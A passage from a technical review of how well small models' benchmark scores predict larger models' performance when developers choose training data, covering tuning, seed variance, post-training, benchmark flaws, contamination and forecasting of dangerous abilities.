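The three researchers who wrote the 39% paper also worked on the neural network that forecasts scores from the first 20% of a training run. The network's results support part of their criticism. When Hu and colleagues gave the network the model's average performance on web text in addition to its past accuracies, the forecasts were worse on eight of ten tests than with past accuracies alone. On HellaSwag, the average error rose from 0.9 to 1.8 points. The full network, which takes the probabilities of individual tokens as input, forecasts CommonsenseQA to within 2.6 points, so a test can be irregular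 in one study and still be fairly predictable. BoolQ remains difficult to forecast, with an error of 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for always predicting the average score.

The criticism matters most for choosing data. A 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 39% paper, cites earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, architecture or training settings. This would explain why loss on C4 worked so well for forecasting the ARC scores of OLMo 2, whose small and large models shared one data mixture. When the training data differs, equal loss no longer implies equal abilities. A developer comparing data recipes can't rely on loss on general text, but can still rank the recipes by their scores or likelihoods on the benchmark itself, without fitting a curve.

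### Badly tuned small models

Scaling laws can also disappear because some of the models were trained badly. Lourie and colleagues tested how many combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) a researcher has to try at each model size to find a scaling law for loss. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million.

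With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too scattered for a reliable fit. A law appeared with 64, but it extrapolated poorly. It was accurate only with 256. Other choices, such as how to count parameters, made much less difference.

Small models need more tries because fewer combinations of settings come close to the best for them. The share is 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations has a 72% chance (0.921^4) of finding none this good at the smaller size and a 27% chance at the larger one. With too little tuning, the smallest models look worse than they should, which makes improvement with size look faster than it is.

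Thorough tuning takes little compute at this scale. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million, so trying 256 combinations on the smallest models takes only 0.4% of that.

Even a well-tuned scaling law becomes unreliable when extrapolated far beyond the models it was fitted to. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of runs, the laws gave similar predictions near the data but very different values for the floor that loss approaches. This uncertainty affected a comparison of two model designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which put normalization layers (parts that keep a network's internal numbers in a stable range) in different places. Pre-norm did better at the sizes tested. When extrapolated, post-norm eventually moved ahead if each design had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead if they shared one.

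These experiments concern loss and the design of models, with the training data held fixed. For the choice of data, the closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that a slightly higher learning rate can reverse which of two datasets looks better. They explain the reversal by considering a single training step. With learning rate η, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

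$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

Here g and g_val are the gradients on the training and validation text, which point in the direction where each loss rises fastest, and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how closely the two gradients align. The second measures the effect of curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate.

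Suppose training with learning rate η changes the loss by −3η + 1000η² for recipe A and −2η + 100η² for recipe B. At a learning rate of 0.0001, A lowers the loss by 0.00029 and B by 0.00020, so A looks better. At 0.002, A lowers it by 0.0020 and B by 0.0036, so B looks better.

Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models at a learning rate of about 0.00001 or less, where the first term dominates. The one-step formula doesn't show that this picks the recipe that is best after tuning. In the example, A is ahead at tiny rates, but B is much better when each recipe is trained at its best rate, which is 0.0015 for A and 0.01 for B. The evidence for using tiny rates therefore comes from the team's experiments with 23 recipes and a proof for random-feature models, which are much simpler networks.

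The experimental evidence for using tiny learning rates in the small runs is fairly strong. At ordinary rates, choosing among the few recipes that small models ranked highest could leave the large model's loss more than 0.25 above the best available. Tiny rates consistently reduced that gap. But if the ranking mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text, a developer still has to choose the right validation text, as C4 and RedPajama illustrate.

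### When the outcome depends on the seed

Two runs that differ only in their random seed can also end up with very different abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers trained small models to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that couldn't. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model per size could see either a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds.

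The same study's half-billion-parameter models also split into two groups on letter-format MMLU. The split remained when the researchers measured the likelihood of the answer instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause it. Ordinary training loss showed no such split, so it would not have revealed the problem. When MMLU questions made up the same 10% of the training text, every run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above chance, so the problem was smaller in the larger model.

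Running a few extra seeds doesn't solve the problem. If two equally good recipes each have a 50% chance of success in any run, three runs of each will give different numbers of successes 69% of the time. A developer who compares averages would then wrongly prefer one recipe.

The MMLU runs all started from fully trained models with the last layer reset, so it is unclear how often sudden splits between seeds happen in ordinary training. DataDecide's scores, which use the cloze format, usually vary by at most about 2 points between seeds. Sudden splits are therefore a bigger concern for letter-format scores, where a model must first learn how to answer.

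### Beyond the sizes tested

DataDecide ranks recipes only for models with a billion parameters and about 100 training tokens per parameter. The forecasts for OLMo 2 extend to 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, which takes well over a thousand times as much compute. But they cover only one data mixture, so they can't show whether recipes would rank in the same order at that scale.

Using a single ratio of tokens to parameters may be a lesser problem. Wang and colleagues varied the ratio up to 160, along with the batch size and other settings, and found that dataset rankings were most sensitive to the learning rate. Their largest models also had about a billion parameters.

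Small runs also rarely need to repeat text. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, so a DataDecide model trained on 100 billion would use less than a tenth of it. A model trained on 6 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu alone would have to go through it more than four times. If repetition makes text less useful, a strict filter could do better than a looser one in small experiments but worse in the final run. Wang and colleagues used each text only once and describe designing small experiments with repeated data as an open problem.

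### After further training

These comparisons use base models. Before release, developers usually fine-tune a base model on example answers, and often apply reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The recipe that produces the best base model may not produce the best model after this further training.

Further training of a base model changes some scores more than others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the score that only the top 2% of further-trained models exceed for a given amount of compute. Base models were close to that score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on competition mathematics and instruction following. The estimated score also rose steadily with compute, whereas base models trained with more compute sometimes scored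 lower than those trained with less.

A knowledge score may therefore change little during later training but be a poor predictor of other abilities. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found only a weak correlation between base models' scores on MMLU-type tests and the finished models' scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. They got better predictions by measuring how well the base model could tell a response that meets all the requirements from one that breaks some of them. This measure correlated at above 0.9 with the finished models' performance and correctly predicted that a particular 4B model would overtake a 7B one after reinforcement learning.

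HumanEval and MBPP do worse as predictors of coding agents, which work through a software project over many steps. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, compared ten base models with their finished versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The table shows Spearman correlations between base and finished models:

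| Score of the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −0.39 | −0.57 |
| MBPP | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| CruxEval, predicting a program's output | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| RepoBench, completing code in a larger project | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Bits-per-byte of a decisive edit | 0.96 | 0.83 |

For the last row, Yu and colleagues replayed successful attempts by strong agents and found the first edit after which the project passed its tests. They then measured the probability each base model gave that edit. As with reference solutions for HumanEval, likelihood is still informative when models solve too few problems for success rates to be useful. Five of the six base models that they ran on SWE-bench Verified solved none.

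With only ten models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.65, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the negative correlations don't show that a high HumanEval score is a bad sign. The base models all scored between 67% and 86% on MBPP, which is too narrow a range to separate them well. This is less of a problem when comparing small models. Each developer also used its own methods for later training, so some of the mismatch may come from those methods rather than from the base models.

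Giving every model the same later training removes that last problem. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes four base models that attempted SWE-bench Verified directly and then received identical fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. The models ranked in the same order before and after fine-tuning. Two random orderings of four models would match 1 time in 24, and the paper presents the result only as a consistency check.

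Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled test, in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* They made 50 versions of a 1B model with different data mixtures, filters and training objectives, then fine-tuned them all on the same tasks. On a group of five common-sense tests that included HellaSwag, scores before fine-tuning correctly predicted which of two versions would do better afterwards in only 57% of the 1,225 pairs.

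Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, did even worse, predicting only 33% of the pairs correctly. Choosing the version with the worse perplexity would have been right about two times out of three. Much of this is probably because the versions were trained on different objectives. Some learned to fill gaps in a text instead of always predicting the next token, which can hurt ordinary perplexity but help with fine-tuning. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on filling gaps, it predicted 70% of the pairs correctly.

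The 57% isn't enough to conclude that fine-tuning scrambles rankings of data recipes in general, because the versions differed in more than their data. The five tests also include BoolQ and WinoGrande, on which small models rank recipes at about chance level even without fine-tuning. Predictions were more accurate for pairs with a large difference in final performance.

Reinforcement learning can preserve differences between models or almost erase them. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and found that those with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterward. But *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that high scores after fine-tuning can be a misleading guide to results after reinforcement learning. In one of its experiments, Qwen3 models that had been fine-tuned differently had very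 similar scores after reinforcement learning.

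## How should these benchmarks be used to make decisions?

Small models' scores on these five benchmarks can rule out weak data recipes, but choosing among the best few often requires larger runs. Developers learn the most from the smallest models by measuring the likelihood of correct answers, and switch to accuracy and pass rates as models grow. Choosing data by even a highly predictable score can favor the wrong data, such as text that resembles exam questions, so developers also need tests that they don't use to make their choices. Successful forecasts on these five benchmarks are weak evidence that dangerous abilities can be forecast.

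### Olmo 3's two suites

No single scoring method worked at every model size for Olmo 3, so Ettinger and colleagues built two test suites. The Base Easy suite uses only bits-per-byte and is meant for models of up to about a billion parameters. The Base Main suite uses accuracy and pass rates. They use it to guide the final pretraining run and midtraining, a shorter stage in which the model trains on 100 billion tokens of selected text.

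To find the model sizes at which each suite is informative, the team scored 25 small models from the OLMo 2 forecasting project and 70 open models from other developers. The largest model they trained from scratch to compare data had a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The Main suite was too hard for models of that size to show improvement, but bits-per-byte was informative even at 190 million parameters.

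With 43 tasks to follow, the team mostly looked at averages over groups. They collected 23,000 scores from the 70 open models and treated two tests as similar if they ranked the models in a similar order. A clustering program merged the most similar tests step by step, and the team then moved a few by hand so that each group had one format. The five benchmarks ended up as follows:

| Benchmark | Group in the Easy suite | Group in the Main suite | Score in the Main suite |
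|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Question answering | Science subjects in one multiple-choice group, the rest in another | Letter-format accuracy |
| ARC | Question answering | Multiple choice, science | Letter-format accuracy |
| HellaSwag | Question answering | Short written answers | Cloze accuracy |
| MBPP | Code | Code | pass@1 and pass@16 |
| HumanEval | Code | Code | pass@1 and pass@16 |

Although HellaSwag doesn't ask the model to write an answer, it is grouped with tests that mostly do, because cloze scores and written answers rank models similarly. Letter-format scores rank them differently. In *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, Heineman (2026) attributes the grouping to format, since written-answer tests changed groups when the team turned them into multiple-choice ones. Two benchmarks can therefore rank models similarly because they share a format, even if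 they test different abilities.

The Easy suite is useful only if models that do better on it also do better on the Main suite. Ettinger and colleagues checked this by measuring the rank correlation between the two. If the models in that check varied as widely in size as those in the scaling analysis, a high correlation would be weaker evidence than DataDecide's, because large models beat small ones on both suites regardless of their training data.

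Choosing data by loss on general web text would have led the team to a different decision. In Heineman's comparison of 7B models trained on 500 billion tokens, the Olmo 3 data gave a worse loss on C4 than the older OLMo 2 data, but better bits-per-byte on mathematics and MBPP.

### From scores to a training mixture

The team used the Easy suite to calculate a recipe as well as to compare finished ones. They trained models on random mixtures and fitted formulas to the results, as Wettig and colleagues had done for MMLU and HellaSwag, but for the whole suite. Each model had 30 million parameters and 3 billion training tokens, and the rule of thumb was to train five models for each category of text, or about 120 for 24 web topics. The team then searched for the mixture with the lowest average prediction, while limiting how often any text could repeat.

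By the 6ND formula, training 120 such models takes about 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.006% of the compute for the 32B model's main pretraining run. In 1B models, the new web mixture lowered bits-per-byte by an average of 0.056 compared with the natural proportions. Bits-per-byte rose on 13 of the 54 tasks, by at most 0.035. This is good evidence that the choice carried over from 30 million parameters to a billion, but the comparison did not include the much larger final models, at 7B and 32B.

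For midtraining, the team tested one dataset at a time by continuing to train an existing model. In a typical test, one model trained on 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion of web text, and a second trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Promising datasets then went into a full 100-billion-token trial.

The team also fine-tuned the models from these full trials to see whether the gains lasted. Between the first and third trial mixtures, the average base score rose from 49.7 to 50.7, but the average after fine-tuning rose only from 35.2 to 35.3. The fifth mixture raised the two averages to 53.1 and 37.3. Because a one-point gain in base scores can almost disappear after fine-tuning, this check is worth doing, and it takes little compute.

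### A simpler procedure

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, used a simpler procedure for SmolLM3, a 3B model trained on 11 trillion tokens. According to the company's *The Smol Training Playbook*, the team ran its experiments by training either the full 3B model for 100 billion tokens or a 1B model for 45 billion. A 1B run took about a day and a half on eight high-end GPUs.

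The team scored multiple-choice tests in the cloze format in these experiments and added the letter format in the main run. They left HumanEval out of the 1B experiments and used it only with the 3B model. Measuring bits-per-byte on HumanEval's reference solutions could have given them some information about programming ability at 1B.

To save time, they also used only 1,000 questions from most benchmarks. The Olmo 3 team had switched from samples of that size to full test sets. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 questions and 0.5 points with all of HellaSwag. Using 1,000 questions is reasonable for finding large effects but not for separating close candidates.

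Under Hugging Face's rule, a change that hurts a small model can be ruled out, but one that helps needs to be confirmed in a longer run. The rule makes more sense as a way to limit the harm from mistakes than as a claim that rejections are more likely to be right, which DataDecide doesn't support. Whenever small models put two recipes in the wrong order, one looks too good and the other looks too bad, so rejections are wrong as often as acceptances. But a team with dozens of ideas loses little by rejecting a good one, while a harmful change affects the whole final run.

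Experiments can take a substantial share of the compute budget. The SmolLM3 team ran more than 100, which used 115,200 GPU-hours, or 42% as much as the main run.

### What 80% decision accuracy is worth

Magnusson and colleagues' figure of about 80% means that about 60 of 300 pairs of recipes come out in the wrong order. These mistakes matter most when the large models trained on the two recipes perform very differently, and hardly matter when they are almost tied.

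A simple model gives an idea of the size. Suppose the large models' scores for 25 recipes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose also that the small models' scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ with the large models' scores. A standard result for two such variables is

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A decision accuracy of 80% then corresponds to a correlation of 0.81. In the large models, the wrongly ordered pairs are 1.1 points apart on average, and the correctly ordered pairs are 2.6 points apart. Most errors are therefore between recipes that perform similarly.

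A developer usually wants one good recipe and doesn't need the order of the other 24. In this model, the best of 25 recipes scores 3.9 points above the mean on average, and the small models' favorite scores 0.81 × 3.9, or 3.2 points above it. Choosing the favorite therefore costs about 0.75 points:

| Decision accuracy | Correlation ρ | Average loss from choosing the small models' favorite |
|---|---|---|
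| 50% | 0 | 3.93 points |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.62 points |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.75 points |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.19 points |

Wang and colleagues measure this kind of loss directly and call it top-k decision regret. A developer trains large models on the k recipes that did best in small models and keeps the best result. The regret is the gap between that result and the one the best recipe overall would have given. In the example, training large models on three recipes instead of one cuts the average regret from 0.75 to about 0.2 points.

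Larger runs are most useful when the leading recipes score close together at small scale. In this example, two recipes that tie in the small models still differ by 1.3 points on average in the large ones, so picking one at random loses about 0.7 points on average compared with picking the better one. If one recipe leads by a full standard deviation of the small models' scores, picking it loses only about 0.15 points on average, so a larger run helps much less.

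How much compute the larger run adds also matters. Training a DataDecide 1B model takes less than 0.1% of the compute of Olmo 3 32B's main pretraining run, so testing three finalists at that size would add only about 0.2%. If the final model has only a billion parameters, even one 530M run adds 24%, which is a lot of compute for a fraction of a point. A larger run won't help if its scores are still near chance, as pass rates often are at a billion parameters. In that case, the developer should change the metric first.

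Real recipes can violate the model's assumptions. Several may be variants of the same dataset, and the ones that lead at small scale may share a weakness that appears only in larger runs, such as a filter so strict that the final run must repeat text. DataDecide's scores are public, so researchers can check how close the wrongly ordered pairs are on each benchmark.

### Flawed questions can give steady scores

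Predictability is no guarantee that a benchmark measures the right thing. HellaSwag is often the easiest of the five to forecast, yet many of its questions have problems. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine the 10,042 questions that developers normally use, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of human annotators:

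| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Wildly implausible false endings | 85.1% |
| Grammar or spelling errors in false endings | 68.6% |
| Grammar or spelling errors in the context | 30.9% |
| Grammar or spelling errors in the real ending | 24.1% |
| More than one correct ending | 8.0% |
| Another ending better than the one marked correct | 1.1% |

HellaSwag's false endings are meant to seem absurd to people, so an implausible ending isn't necessarily a defect. One recommends vinyl car seats four times in a single list. But models can often reject such endings without using the context, which is a problem.

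When Chizhov and colleagues removed the context, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. That figure includes questions that a model got wrong both times, so the change in accuracy is more informative. Llama 3.2 1B scored 62% with the context and about 47% without it. Guessing would give 25%, so more than half of the model's advantage over guessing didn't depend on the context. Qwen 2.5 32B scored about 84% with the context and 62% without it.

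These flaws don't necessarily make scores erratic, because every model answers the same flawed questions. They may make HellaSwag more predictable, if models become steadily better at recognizing fluent English. But a recipe could then win by improving fluency rather than common sense. Bits-per-byte ignores the faulty false endings, but it rewards a model for predicting the errors in the real ones. Scoring each recipe with and without the context would show how much of its lead depends on understanding the situation.

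The programming tests can also mislead in other ways. In Ettinger and colleagues' comparison of base models, Granite 3.3 8B scored 0.0% on HumanEval but 48.5% on MBPP. A model that solves almost half of MBPP's Python problems can surely solve some of HumanEval's, so the zero probably comes from a mismatch between the model and the test's format.

### Leaked test questions

Contamination, the leaking of test questions into the training text, can also raise a score without improving the underlying ability. *Gaperon*, a 2025 report on a family of French and English models, shows that data filters can make contamination worse. The team hid benchmark questions in a large collection of web text and had several quality classifiers rank all the documents. The classifiers that led to more efficient training generally ranked the benchmark questions higher.

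Suppose one document in a million contains a test question, and a filter keeps the best 10% of documents. If all the documents with test questions pass, they make up one in 100,000 of the documents kept, ten times their original share. A developer who compares filters by benchmark scores may then favor the one that concentrates the leaked questions.

Removing exact copies is only a partial solution. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search of the training data for a group of open models, looking for any eight consecutive words or tokens that also appear in a benchmark. The search found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data for which results were available, but this method misses questions that somebody has paraphrased or translated.

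Soofi S, a German and English model, was accidentally trained on paraphrased evaluation questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Its developers deliberately included paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks, but their software selected questions by the label "train", which in GPQA covered the evaluation questions. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the leak was not visible in the score curves during training. After a later audit, the team removed questions from four benchmarks.

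Leaked test questions don't always raise scores. Ettinger and colleagues ran Olmo 3's midtraining with and without the leaked questions they had found. Removing them lowered scores on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD and on Minerva MATH. But it raised the score on GSM8K, even though the original data contained the whole test, probably because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test. The lower DROP score is also hard to interpret, because the team also removed over 60,000 of DROP's official training questions, and practice on those could improve a model's reading without it memorizing any test answers.

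### Choosing data that resembles the test

A recipe can also gain an advantage without containing a single test question, by giving the model practice at the same kind of task. For Olmo 3, the team had GPT-4o mini turn discussions from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. They also created step-by-step solutions to mathematics, programming and logic problems. The table shows how adding each dataset changed the scores, in points, compared with web text alone:

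| Added data | MMLU | ARC | HumanEval | GSM8K | Short written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from Reddit | +3.2 | +2.6 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −1.5 | +0.1 | +11.6 | +8.4 | −0.8 |

A developer who looked only at MMLU and ARC would choose the Reddit questions and probably reject the reasoning data. The 1.5-point loss on HumanEval is only two or three problems, but the 11.6-point gain from the reasoning data is too large to ignore.

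The gain on MMLU could come from academic knowledge or from training on multiple-choice questions, since both MMLU and ARC used the letter format here. Cloze scores would help separate the two. Ettinger and colleagues keep question-and-answer data out of the main pretraining stage, partly because its outsized effect on scores can distort comparisons between other data sources. Developers could also give every candidate model the same short training in the test's format before comparing them.

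Automatic searches for a data mixture make it easier to overfit to the benchmarks, because they find whatever mixture lowers the chosen scores. The search for Olmo 3 greatly increased the share of web text on science, mathematics, technology and software. When the team replaced the full set of tests with a set emphasizing question answering, mathematics or programming, the search produced a different mixture that favored that ability. The choice of benchmarks therefore partly reflects what the developer wants the model to be good at. Heineman puts the number of test questions at about 100,000, and they help select trillions of tokens of text.

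Tests that the developer never consults can reveal overfitting. Ettinger and colleagues set aside four and didn't run Olmo 3 on them until its release. One was LBPP, a newer set of Python problems. Three base models with almost identical HumanEval scores did very differently on it:

| Base model | HumanEval | LBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 65.8% | 21.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 65.5% | 30.3% |
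| Qwen 2.5 32B | 65.6% | 40.3% |

One would expect this pattern if HumanEval had guided Olmo 3's development too closely. It isn't proof, because the other two models may be better at harder problems or have trained on text that resembles LBPP. But it shows that models with equal HumanEval scores can differ greatly in programming ability. A set-aside test is most useful when it differs substantially from the ones used in development. MMLU-Pro, another of the four, is closely related to MMLU, so data chosen to resemble MMLU could raise both scores.

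### Forecasting dangerous abilities

Some researchers hope to use forecasts for safety as well as for choosing data. OpenAI's GPT-4 report argues that knowing a model's abilities before training can improve decisions about safety and deployment. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) says that reliable scaling laws would help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. A developer could then prepare tests and safeguards before the model exists.

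Their own results show how an ordinary forecast could fail at this. They fitted a standard scaling law to GSM8K scores from models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, most of which solved almost no problems. For a model trained with a thousand times as much compute, the forecast was 13 points below the true score of 25.9%. They reduced the error to less than 3 points by also testing the small models with hints of varying strength. A stronger model that had seen the solution provided these hints by influencing the choice of each token.

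Suppose a developer had planned extra safeguards for any model expected to succeed at a dangerous task more than 20% of the time. With the same scores and error, the ordinary forecast would have been about 13%, and the developer would have trained the model without those safeguards. Overestimates and underestimates do about equal harm when someone is choosing data, but an underestimate can be much worse in a safety decision. Average error over many tests is therefore the wrong measure of reliability for safety decisions.

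The five benchmarks are also unusually easy to forecast because every question has a short reference answer, and even tiny models can show progress in the likelihood they assign to it. An attack on a computer network may take hundreds of steps and can succeed in many ways, so there may be no single answer whose likelihood is worth measuring. The hints used by van Adrichem and colleagues require either a correct solution or a stronger model, and their tests cover mathematics and academic questions, not dangerous tasks.

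Further training and software tools can add abilities that a base model's scores don't predict. Yu and colleagues compared ten base models and found that those with higher HumanEval scores did no better as coding agents. An accurate HumanEval forecast would therefore have been little help in predicting which models could work through a large software project, and even less help in predicting which could attack one.

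Forecasts are safer for scheduling tests than for replacing them. A developer can start testing earlier in training when the forecast is high, but a low forecast doesn't justify skipping tests of the actual model, including versions with further training and tools.
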